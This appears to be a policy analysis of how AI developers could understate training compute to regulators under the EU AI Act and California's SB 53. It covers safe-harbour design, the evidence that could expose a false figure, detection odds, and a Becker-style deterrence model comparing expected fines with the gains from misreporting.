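### Choices for a drafter

A new safe harbour could combine these approaches, for instance by excusing errors within a numerical margin only if the estimate was honest.

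A margin that excuses both overstatement and understatement matches the way engineers describe uncertainty, but developers near a threshold gain by understating. A developer that always reports the low end of its range can report any model of up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP as below the EU's threshold. A one-sided margin, which excuses only overstatement, removes that option. But a careful developer with 30% uncertainty could then safely stay silent only if its estimate was below about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so firms that had no duty to notify would do so to protect themselves. Another option is to excuse an understated figure but still require notification when the true total crosses the threshold. EU law is already close to this, though it means honest firms must keep counting after they have made their estimate.

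A rule could also make developers choose their method before training begins. Otherwise the developer in the hypothetical run could calculate both totals, 1.2 × 10^25 and 0.95 × 10^25, and report the lower one. Even then, a developer could pick the method that usually gives a low result for its kind of training. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and use the harmonic mean, a kind of average that falls closer to the lower number. Here it would be about 1.06 × 10^25, still above the threshold. Fixing one formula in law would be riskier, because training methods change. For networks whose parameters are single bits, Erben and colleagues estimate from energy use that the multiplier of six could fall to about 0.16. If the old formula still applied, a developer of such a model could face duties meant for a run nearly 40 times as large. Developers should therefore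 be able to change methods between runs if they explain why and show what the old method would have given.

Record-keeping is the easiest condition to add, because large developers already track their computing costs closely. A dated note of the method, the assumed utilisation and the expected range is good evidence of what a developer believed. Erben and colleagues would also have developers keep cluster specifications for each phase, measured utilisation, running time and details of the model's design. They advise regulators to accept averages, because a cluster of 100,000 chips suffers a hardware failure about every 30 minutes and individual chip logs would be unmanageable. But developers write these records themselves, so one could invent a pessimistic utilisation forecast and document it thoroughly. The rule should therefore also require utilisation figures from the developer's earlier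 runs, which would make the forecast easier to test. Strict record-keeping can also hurt a small firm that estimated well but lost its logs when a cloud contract ended. It would be fairer if missing records shifted the burden of proof to the developer without ending its protection. SB 53 offers a precedent for how long to keep records, since it requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of redacted documents for five years.

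A duty to correct the figure limits the damage from an honest mistake. It also makes the authority's case much simpler, since the authority need only show that the developer learned the true total and did nothing. But if the duty begins only when the developer knows about the error, a developer can avoid it by never comparing its estimate with its logs. Requiring a fresh total at fixed checkpoints would solve this. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify when they have committed the chips, when training ends and when the model is final, and a drafter could use the same points. A correction deadline of two weeks would match the EU's deadline for notification. Honest firms would suffer if they had to report every small drift in utilisation, so the duty should apply only to errors that take the total across a compute threshold or exceed, say, 10%. They would also suffer if the authority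 could treat a prompt correction as an admission of negligence. Barring that use would protect firms that made a mistake, whereas reduced penalties for self-reporting can also benefit firms that lied.

The last choice is whether a developer should lose protection if its errors keep falling on the same side. If high and low errors are equally likely, the chance of four low ones in a row is 1 in 16, which is suspicious but does not prove dishonesty. Honest methods are also often biased. The simple architecture formula always omits the same work, so a developer that uses it will be slightly low every time, and a rule that removed protection automatically would punish it for using a consistent method. Few developers train enough models near a threshold for a pattern to appear quickly, and the authority can see a pattern only if it has discovered the true totals. A dishonest developer could also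 hide the pattern by overstating the compute of its largest models, where an extra 20% would not change its duties, and understating the one model near the threshold. The rule would work better if it counted only errors that changed which duties applied, and if the second such error led to an outside check of the developer's method before the developer lost its protection.

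## How a false compute figure comes to light

An authority can judge whether an error was honest only after learning of it. No authority in the EU or the United States measures training compute itself, so each depends on evidence that someone else holds. The table lists the main sources. Its last column assumes that the evidence is genuine and that the authority has it.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Can an authority compel it today? | Smallest understatement it could prove |
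|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | The developer | Yes: the Commission under Article 91, US attorneys general by subpoena | A few per cent |
| Cloud bills and usage records | The cloud company, with copies at the developer | From the developer, yes; from the cloud company, only by US subpoena | Two- to threefold |
| Chip sales | Chip makers and resellers | Only by US subpoena | None, because they show capacity only |
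| Electricity use | The developer, the data centre, the power company | The developer's own energy figure, yes | Two- to threefold |
| Outside estimates | Research groups | No need, since they are public | None; grounds for suspicion from about threefold |
| The model's performance | Anyone who can test the model | Yes: the Commission can demand access under Article 92 | None; grounds for suspicion from about fivefold |
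| Staff | Employees and contractors | Only by US subpoena; otherwise they must volunteer | Any size, if they bring documents |
| Official access to the model | The AI Office, once it asks | Yes, under Article 92 | Little, because access fixes only the parameter count |

### The developer's own records

Only the developer's records can settle a dispute about a 20% difference. The hardware-based method needs utilisation logs for the whole run and the chips' peak speed in the number format used. The architecture-based method needs the number of active parameters and tokens in each phase. Logs are less exact when several jobs shared the same chips, because monitoring tools cannot divide a chip's activity between the jobs. The records can also show whether the developer knew the true total.

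Erben and colleagues suggest that the authority collect both estimates and compare them. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two for innocent reasons, but Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which differ almost thirteenfold, would meet that test. Estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 and 0.95 × 10^25 would fall within the innocent range, although they are on opposite sides of the EU threshold. If the gap were between twofold and tenfold, the authority would have to ask for the inputs to each calculation.

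This comparison tests whether the provider's numbers agree with each other, and Erben and colleagues concede that it cannot detect fraud in the numbers themselves. To confirm the numbers directly, the authority, or someone it trusts, would need access to the hardware. Without that access, the authority needs a figure from a different source.

### Cloud bills and chip sales

Many developers rent their chips. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. To bill a customer, a cloud company must know how many chips it supplied and for how long. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for weeks, Erben and colleagues would count that as evidence of a large training run. Billing records can therefore help show that an undeclared run took place and check the size of a declared one.

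The developer that ran 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days could have performed at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, even at full speed. At the 20% to 60% utilisation typical of language model training, the total would be between 1.5 and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer reported just under 10^25 FLOP, the chip time on its bill would imply 13% utilisation, and the authority would have good reason to ask for the logs.

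A low rate would not prove a lie, because some kinds of training use chips much less efficiently. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The difference between these two ranges shows how little outsiders know about reinforcement learning's efficiency.

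A company's total compute budget is weaker evidence of a model's training compute than the bill for one cluster. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These other jobs tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending. Even so, a developer that rented enough capacity for 10^26 FLOP in a year could honestly report that its largest model took 10^25 FLOP.

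The figures for the two Chinese companies come from the documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax disclosed 141 million dollars of research compute over a year. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about prices and pre-training utilisation, that sum would buy between 2.5 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a nearly fivefold range that does not account for how much went into any one model. Denain and Wu expect more such evidence if OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public.

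Article 91 applies to model providers, so the Commission can use it to demand a developer's copies of its cloud invoices, but not the cloud company's. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. An EU duty on cloud companies would need enforcement abroad or help from governments such as that of the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud company for records as proof of compliance. An honest developer near a threshold might welcome that, since the records would support its figure.

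Chip makers and resellers know who bought large numbers of chips, but their sales records show only how much compute a buyer could use. Meta has publicly announced a purchase of 350,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours. Sales records are more useful for helping a regulator decide which companies to question, since few own enough hardware for a run above the threshold.

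### Electricity and the size of data centres

Chips use electricity at a roughly known rate, so energy use gives another estimate of chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the organisation builds its database of models, multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses. An H100 rated at 700 watts therefore accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts. The cluster of 10,000 would draw about 14 megawatts and use about 30 gigawatt-hours in 90 days.

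An authority could also run the calculation backwards, inferring about 21.6 million chip-hours from 30 gigawatt-hours, and from those the same range of 1.5 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, and the Commission can request that figure under Article 91. Erben and colleagues propose this check because the authority can make the estimate itself. The check would be stronger if the energy figure came from a meter at the data centre, but the Act gives the Commission no power to demand readings from a power company.

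The size of a company's data centres is much weaker evidence of the compute used in a single run. OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and estimates that one million could support dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. Regulators could also look for undeclared clusters with satellite images or by tracking energy use. Erben and colleagues would use such intrusive methods only as a last resort, for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

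### Outside estimates and how far off they can be

Researchers outside the companies publish their own compute figures, and Epoch AI's are the best known. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it believes took less, though it cannot rule them out. An authority can use these figures without permission, but they have wide margins of error.

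Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades and gives each a 90% range. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Suppose an authority questions any developer whose reported figure falls below the estimate's range. If errors in the estimates are equally likely in either direction and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the authority questions a developer is as follows.

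| Grade of estimate | Honest figure | Figure 30% too low | Figure ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (±3x) | 5% | 13% | 96% |
| Likely (±10x) | 5% | 8% | 50% |
| Speculative (±31x) | 5% | 7% | 29% |

A good outside estimate almost always exposes a tenfold understatement of training compute. But even the best grade of estimate detects a 30% understatement only slightly more often than it casts suspicion on an honest developer, which happens 5% of the time.

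Estimates also tend to be best when the developer has published details of the training run, which is when regulators need them least. Epoch AI calculated the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from the model's parameter count and the size of its training data, which Meta had published. It calls its figure for GPT-4 speculative because it relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI worked from Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

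Published estimates have also fallen behind new models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, so it contains no 2026 models. In July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Leading developers have kept expanding their clusters, and at least some of their 2026 models have probably passed that size. There are therefore probably few, if any, leading 2026 models with a published estimate to check the developer's figure against.

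### Performance that does not fit the figure

Models trained with more compute generally score higher on standard tests, so a score that is high for a model's reported compute can suggest that the reported figure is too low. Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. The scores are public for any model on sale, and the Commission can demand access to one that is not.

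Epoch AI tested the method of estimating training compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it already knew. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator relying on scores alone would have wrongly accused its developer of hiding a model above the EU threshold.

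Newer models are harder to judge this way, because better training methods achieve the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, since it would probably have overstated the model's compute. It also excluded reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer a question and which most leading developers now sell. Erben and colleagues see performance tests as a way to spot-check models whose compute is clearly below the threshold. That seems the right use, as an unexpectedly good score can justify a request for the logs, but courts should not accept it as proof.

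### Staff who speak up

A single engineer with a copy of the utilisation logs could expose an understatement of 5%, which no outside check can do. Even without documents, an insider can tell the authority which cluster and dates to ask about. The Commission's merger cases also suggest that people matter more than calculations in exposing false statements, since third parties alerted it to those made by General Electric and Sigma-Aldrich.

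The AI Office has a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of general-purpose models, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), they can report in any EU language through a secure inbox, then follow the case and answer questions without giving their names. A company that builds products on someone else's model has a separate channel for complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, but it must identify itself. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about these duties.

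The EU's whistleblower directive prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act, but it works through member states' laws. Many of the people who know a compute figure work in San Francisco, where those laws would be hard to enforce against an employer, so anonymity is more useful to them.

In California, SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who keeps the cluster's logs may not qualify, though an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or managers, but not to the European Commission. Large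 frontier developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on their reports.

There are no public figures on the use of either scheme. California's SB 53 requires the state's Attorney General to publish yearly statistics on reports from covered employees, starting by January 2027.

The number of people who know about a false figure probably matters as much as legal protection for whistleblowers. Suppose 50 people know that a developer has hidden a large model, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 39%. If only the three people who prepared a slightly low figure know about it, the chance is about 3%. The 1% is a guess, but the contrast holds for any small probability.

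### Official access, and checks that do not exist yet

Under Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can count a model's parameters but not the tokens used to train it. The AI Act also doesn't allow the Commission to search a model provider's offices, although it can search companies' offices in competition cases.

Researchers have proposed stronger checks. Egan and Heim (2023) outlined a scheme in which cloud companies would identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, much as banks identify theirs. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version covering foreign customers. Shavit (2023) proposed chips that log their own activity for regulators to inspect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) listed further options, including compulsory reporting by cloud companies, an international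 register of AI chips, and monitoring that shows the type of work on a cluster without exposing its content. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license advanced models the way aviation regulators certify aircraft, called urgently for research on tracking compute and later for stronger whistleblower protection.

Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that checks based on the provider's own documents were highly feasible, while monitoring built into hardware was not yet available. The same year, Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent ways for governments to check each other's AI development. Three rely on chips or devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers and inspectors. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

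### What Danish taxpayers hid

Cloud companies could one day report their customers' compute directly to regulators, as employers report wages to tax authorities. The best evidence on how much that kind of reporting helps comes from income tax. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven and colleagues (2011) describe an experiment they ran with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. They thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year they sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some of a certain audit and others of a 50% chance of one.

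The audits found that people had hidden about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported to the authority, and about 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was small. The letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, because people already declared almost all of it.

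Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes paid their taxes more because they could not cheat than because they did not want to. A developer's compute figure today resembles self-reported income, since nobody else sends the authority a number to compare it with. But the 40% figure should not be applied to developers, because it describes thousands of individuals and small businesses. Only a few large companies train models near the thresholds, and they have lawyers, auditors and many employees who know the facts.

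The general lesson probably carries over to cloud companies, but in a weaker form. An employer reports the same sum that the authority taxes. A cloud company would report chip-hours, and converting those to operations requires an uncertain estimate of utilisation. Its reports could therefore rule out a tenfold understatement of a run on rented chips, but not one of 30%, unless it also supplied measurements of the chips' activity.

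The reporter also has to be independent. An employer normally gains nothing by hiding an employee's wages, and a cloud company selling to a developer at arm's length is in much the same position. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams use data centres that their parent companies own, so a report from the data centre would come from the same corporate group as the compute figure. This makes them more like self-employed taxpayers than employees. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research, so third-party reporting would cover nearly everything it does.

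### From suspicion to punishment

Most of the checks above raise only the chance of detection, but p also depends on proof and punishment. An outside estimate or a surprising test score gives the authority a reason to ask questions, but proof nearly always requires the developer's records or a witness.

The ranges below are estimates based on judgement. They apply to a deliberate understatement by a provider in the EU over the five years in which the Commission can normally impose a fine. In the large case, a developer used 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and stated 9.5 × 10^24. In the small case, a developer used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and stated 9.1 × 10^24, which is 30% too low.

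| | Tenfold understatement | 30% understatement |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 30–60% | 3–10% |
| Proved, if detected | 50–80% | 20–40% |
| Punished, if proved | 40–80% | 30–60% |
| Probability of punishment, p | about 6–38% | about 0.2–2.4% |
| Using the middle of each range | about 18% | about 1% |

Outside estimates, where they exist, would raise suspicion of a tenfold misstatement 29% to 96% of the time, but most 2026 models have none. Detection would therefore depend mainly on staff, many of whom would know about the misstatement. Once the Commission has the logs, proof should be fairly easy, because differences in method would not explain a tenfold gap.

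Outside checks would almost never reveal that a figure was off by 30%, and few people would need to know about it. The developer could also defend its figure by arguing about which operations count, or by pointing out that two approved methods often give results more than 30% apart. The Commission would have to show that the developer knew the figure was wrong or was careless.

The estimates for punishment are based on little evidence, mainly the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act. The table gives lower odds of punishment for a small error because the Commission might prefer to have the developer correct it and start complying.

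In California, p is probably near the bottom of each range or below it, because the state has no routine way to request compute figures and may have only one year to sue. The 12.5% in the earlier example is a reasonable guess for a large understatement in the EU, but at least five times too high for a small one.

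## Comparing the expected sanction with the gain

Whether the penalties deter misreporting depends on the size of the sanction and the gain as well as on p, which is estimated at about 18% for a tenfold understatement in the EU and about 1% for a 30% one. A 1% chance of losing 600 million euros outweighs a gain of 5 million, but an 18% chance of losing 1 million does not. The gain is harder to estimate than the sanction because no developer publishes what it would save by lying.

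### Becker's model

This comparison comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) argues that a person commits an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

Becker wrote the value of an offence to the offender as

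EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

Y is the offender's income, including the gain from the offence; f is the punishment expressed in money; and U is the value the offender puts on a given income. The offender pays f with probability p and otherwise keeps all of Y.

Suppose a developer values every euro equally, so that U(Y) is simply Y. The expected result of lying is then Y − p × f. An honest developer ends up with Y − G, because it bears the costs that a false figure avoids. With the full sanction S in place of f, lying pays when

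Y − p × S > Y − G, which means p × S < G.

This is the earlier deterrence condition in reverse, with the same break-even probability, G / S.

A developer that values every euro equally is risk-neutral, and treats a 1% chance of losing 600 million euros as equal to a certain loss of 6 million. A risk-averse developer would pay more than 6 million to avoid that risk, so a lower probability of punishment is enough to deter it. Becker showed that risk-averse offenders respond more to a heavier punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its probability, and that the reverse holds for offenders who like risk. The studies he cited, of seven felonies such as robbery and car theft, found that probability usually mattered more. These studies are weak evidence about AI companies, but a start-up about to run out of money may behave like someone who enjoys risk, since it cannot lose more than it has.

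Becker also noticed that if only the product p × f matters, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily, because detection costs money and fines do not. AI laws limit this approach by capping the fine. Once the fine is at its maximum, an authority can raise the expected sanction only by raising p or by adding other losses for the offender.

The break-even formula, G / S, assumes that a developer keeps its gain even after it is caught. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on false reporting in supply chains, covers the case where a liar who is caught loses the gain. In the notation used here, its condition for deterrence is S > G × (1 − p) / p, so the break-even probability is G / (G + S). For a gain of 5 million and a sanction of 15 million, that is 25% instead of 33%. A developer that must run the tests it skipped loses most of the money it saved, but the Commission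 cannot take back two months of early sales. G / S is therefore the better formula when most of the gain comes from releasing sooner.

The same paper considers several parties who falsify a record together and split one gain. If each party risks the full sanction, deterring two parties takes a sanction only half as large as deterring one. This would not help the Commission against a cloud company that altered usage records for a customer, because Article 101 applies only to the model provider.

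### What a false figure saves

Avoiding paperwork is the smallest part of the gain from misreporting. In the Federal Register, the US Commerce Department estimated that its proposed rule of 2024 would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If the maximum of 15 companies shared those hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or about 67,000 dollars at an assumed 200 dollars an hour. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that quarterly reports were too heavy a burden, and asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions (CCIA, 2024). Even if the official estimate was ten times too low, each company would have spent only about 670,000 dollars a year.

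Safety tests and audits cost more. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the extra cost for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at about 980,000 euros, or 0.42% of the estimated 234 million euros a developer would invest in it. This estimate is based on the number of people the work would need, and consists of about 483,000 euros for five additional staff for four months on San Francisco salaries, 138,000 euros for outside evaluators (assuming the model fails the first evaluation and needs a second), and 360,000 euros for documentation and quality management. For a model ten times larger, the extra cost rises only to about 1.4 million euros, or 0.07% of the investment.

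These figures are probably too low now. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had an interest in showing that they were cheap, and it worked from a draft by the European Parliament, not the final Act. The safety chapter of the code of practice also goes far beyond current industry practice, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Providers must complete a full risk management process before they release a new model with systemic risk in the EU, and again before a significant update.

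Other published estimates concern finished AI systems, such as a recruitment tool. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance makes up as much as 17% of a system's total cost, and another that it costs up to 400,000 euros for some types of system. The 17% figure does not apply to a model that cost 234 million euros, because testing and documentation costs grow much more slowly than training costs. Applying it would give about 40 million euros, some forty times the Future Society's estimate.

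A more generous estimate for a large developer today might assume 25 extra staff for a year at 400,000 euros each, plus 2.5 million euros for outside evaluators and security audits. That comes to 12.5 million euros for one model. All of these inputs are assumptions.

Reporting a false figure would save the developer less than the full 12.5 million. It would do some of the testing anyway, because its customers expect it or its published safety framework promises it. If that testing covers half the work, the saving falls to 6.25 million.

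Article 51 also allows a model to qualify for systemic-risk status through evaluations of what it can do, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. The law firm Freshfields notes that the scientific panel can alert the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a systemic risk. A developer that hides the compute behind a capable model may therefore face the same duties a few months later. If the chance of that is 20%, and it would eliminate the saving, the expected saving falls from 6.25 million to 5 million euros. The 20% could easily be too high, since the same paper also asks how the AI Office will spread its scarce resources over so many models.

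The value of an earlier release can be far larger than any of this. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of 20 billion euros has a new model that would add 300 million euros a month to its sales, half of it profit after the cost of running the model. If the EU duties delay the release by two months, the developer loses 300 × 0.5 × 2 = 300 million euros in profit. Only the additional sales count, because customers keep buying the older model during the delay.

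The two-month delay is the weakest assumption. A developer that tests its model during training may lose only a few days, and one that finds a serious problem may lose much longer. The EU duties apply only to models on the EU market, so the developer could release the model elsewhere first. If a quarter of its sales are in the EU, a delay only there costs 75 million euros. If the Commission later designated the model, the developer would still keep this part of the gain, because it would already have had its head start.

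For the large developer, G is about 5 million euros if a false figure saves only compliance costs. It is about 80 million if the figure also avoids a delay in the EU, and about 305 million if it avoids a delay worldwide.

### The maximum fine and the likely fine

The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros is 600 million. If misreporting gains the company 5 million, it loses money on average when the chance of the maximum fine is above 5 / 600, or about 0.8%. The 1% estimated for a 30% understatement is just above that threshold.

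But the Commission has rarely imposed fines close to the maximum for false information. General Electric paid roughly 5% of the maximum in its merger case, and Facebook paid about 44%. If the large developer were fined 5% of the maximum, it would pay 30 million euros and the break-even probability would rise to about 17%. At 44%, it would pay 264 million euros and the break-even probability would be about 1.9%.

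Delay weakens the fine further, because the developer gains now and pays later. The Commission fined Facebook about three years after its false statement, General Electric about two years after, and Sigma-Aldrich about six. If the developer can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine of 30 million euros due in four years costs it the equivalent of

30 / 1.1^4 ≈ 20.5 million euros today.

The break-even probability is then about 24%, above the 18% estimated for a tenfold understatement. On these assumptions, with a fine at the level of General Electric's, the expected gain from even a lie that large would exceed the expected penalty.

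The developer can lose more than the fine, though. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). If the model has EU sales of 1 billion euros a year at a 50% profit margin, and a punished developer has a 10% chance of losing that market for 90 days, the expected loss is about 12 million euros. If exposure also reduces the company's worldwide sales by 0.5% for a year, because customers no longer trust its documentation, the company loses another 50 million in profit.

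The three losses add up to about 92 million euros, or 63 million today if they all fall four years from now. The break-even probability drops from 24% to about 8%. On these guesses, the loss of customers deters the lie more than the fine does. A leak to the press may also be enough to drive customers away without a fine, so counting this loss only when the Commission punishes the developer probably understates it. But nobody has measured how customers react to a false compute figure, and many of them may not care.

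### The cases compared

The table gives the break-even probability for the large developer, for a small one with a turnover of 200 million euros, and for a developer that violates California's SB 53 once. It counts only fines. "None" means that the gain exceeds the fine, so the fine would not deter even if it were certain. All the gains are assumed.

| Case | Gain | Maximum fine | Break-even at the maximum | Break-even at 5% of the maximum, paid after four years |
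|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover 20 billion, compliance costs only | 5 million euros | 600 million euros | 0.8% | 24% |
| The same, plus a delay in the EU | 80 million euros | 600 million euros | 13% | None |
| The same, plus a delay worldwide | 305 million euros | 600 million euros | 51% | None |
| EU, turnover 200 million, compliance costs only | 5 million euros | 15 million euros | 33% | None |
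| The same, plus a delay worldwide | 25 million euros | 15 million euros | None | None |
| California, one violation | 5 million dollars | 1 million dollars | None | None |

The small developer faces a weaker threat than the large one, although its fine could take a much larger share of its turnover. Testing a model costs about the same for any developer, so a saving of 5 million euros is 2.5% of the small developer's turnover and 0.025% of the large one's. The minimum cap of 15 million euros does not offset this difference. The small developer's break-even probability of 33% is near the top of the 6% to 38% range for a tenfold understatement and far above any plausible probability for a 30% understatement. A developer with a turnover of 2 billion euros would face a cap of 60 million and break even at about 8%.

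Avoiding a release delay gives the small developer a further reason to misreport. If its new model would more than double its sales by adding 20 million euros a month, a two-month delay would cost it 20 million in profit at the same margin. Its total gain from misreporting would then be 25 million, which is more than the largest possible fine. Fear of losing investors or access to the EU market might still deter such a company.

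SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at 1 million dollars, so a developer that gains 5 million comes out 4 million ahead even if California is certain to punish it. A year of concealment could produce six violations, in which case the developer would break even at an 83% probability of punishment. But evading SB 53 alone probably gains a developer much less than 5 million. If it saves the developer the 200,000 dollars that writing the required documents costs, the break-even probability for one violation is 20%, which is probably well above the actual probability that California would punish it.

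If a release delay cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, that cost would far exceed SB 53's penalties. But SB 53 lets developers decide how much testing to do, so it is unlikely to cause a delay that long.

Whether the EU's maximum fine deters a large developer from misreporting depends heavily on whether the developer would otherwise delay its release worldwide or only in the EU. An 18% chance of that fine has an expected cost of 108 million euros. That is about a third of the gain from avoiding a worldwide delay, but more than the 80 million euros gained by avoiding an EU delay.

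Developers also choose how far to understate their compute. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a company that copies a rival's model by training on its answers, and assumes that heavier copying is easier to detect. In this setting, penalties of limited size can deter copying completely. A false compute figure is also easier to detect when it is further from the truth, but the gain from misreporting, unlike the gain from copying, does not grow with the size of the lie. Any total under 10^25 FLOP avoids the same duties, so a developer has no reason to understate by more than it needs to. If its model is just over the threshold, it needs only a small lie, which the authority will probably miss. A much larger model needs a large lie, so EU fines should deter misreporting much more effectively for the largest models.

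### When turnover grows faster than the cap

A cap based on the preceding year's turnover lags behind the current revenue of a company that is growing quickly. OpenAI is the clearest example. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) put it near $70 billion by late September 2026, but that figure is uncertain because it came from unnamed sources.

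If the Commission fined OpenAI at the end of 2026, the cap would be 3% of its turnover in 2025, the preceding financial year. Sales were rising that year, so turnover was probably below the annual rate of 20 billion dollars that the company reached. The maximum fine would then be at most about 600 million dollars. At its current rate of 70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much in about three days. A cap of 3% of current sales would be 2.1 billion dollars, or about 11 days of sales.

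The gap matters because the gain from an early release depends on current sales. Suppose, as for the developer with a turnover of 20 billion, that a new model would add 18% to monthly sales, that half of that is profit and that the delay lasts two months. With current sales of 70 billion a year, the delay would cost about 1.05 billion dollars. A 600 million fine would not deter misreporting even if it were certain, because it is smaller than the gain. A 2.1 billion fine would deter it if p were above 50%.

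A slow investigation can close the gap if the cap depends on turnover in the year before the decision. Suppose the developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros doubles it before a decision four years later. The cap rises from 600 million to 1.2 billion euros, which is worth about 820 million today when discounted at 10% a year. This gives the enforcer an awkward incentive to delay. But the developer may stop growing, and if it fails before the decision, the Commission may collect nothing.

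Ownership can matter as much as growth. Freshfields reads the 3% cap as applying to the turnover of the whole corporate group. On that reading, a small laboratory with sales of 200 million euros, owned by a group with sales of 20 billion, faces a cap of 600 million. Its break-even probability for a gain of 5 million is then 0.8%, compared with 33% if it were independent.

### Whether companies reason this way

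Many companies would report honestly even if nobody checked. Becker's model allows for this, because the number of offences depends on p, f and other variables, including a person's willingness to break the law. He suggested that education might make people more law-abiding. A developer's lawyers, its engineers' professional pride and its public commitments could have a similar effect. The break-even probability applies only to developers that would lie if they expected to gain from it.

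Those are the developers a penalty is meant for, however, and their number may not stay small. If one company gains two months on its rivals by lying, its honest rivals lose customers, and their managers may suspect why. Evidence from individuals is not very reassuring either, since the Danish taxpayers hid a large share of the income that only they reported.

The model also treats each report as a single event. *ECO/CPO-DAG* acknowledges this limit in its own formula and adds that repeated dealings and risk aversion strengthen deterrence. A developer must deal with the AI Office over every later model, and can expect closer scrutiny of each one after a proven lie. But the gain can last longer than one report too. Customers who build their products on a model that arrives two months early may stay for years, and the 300 million euros above does not include this longer-term gain.

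Another objection is that individuals decide whether to misreport, and they have more to fear than a fine on their employer. Becker pointed out that people who could earn the most outside prison lose the most by going there, so the threat of prison under the US law against false statements should worry senior AI staff, who earn a great deal. The EU fines only the provider, but a manager caught falsifying a report could still lose their career.

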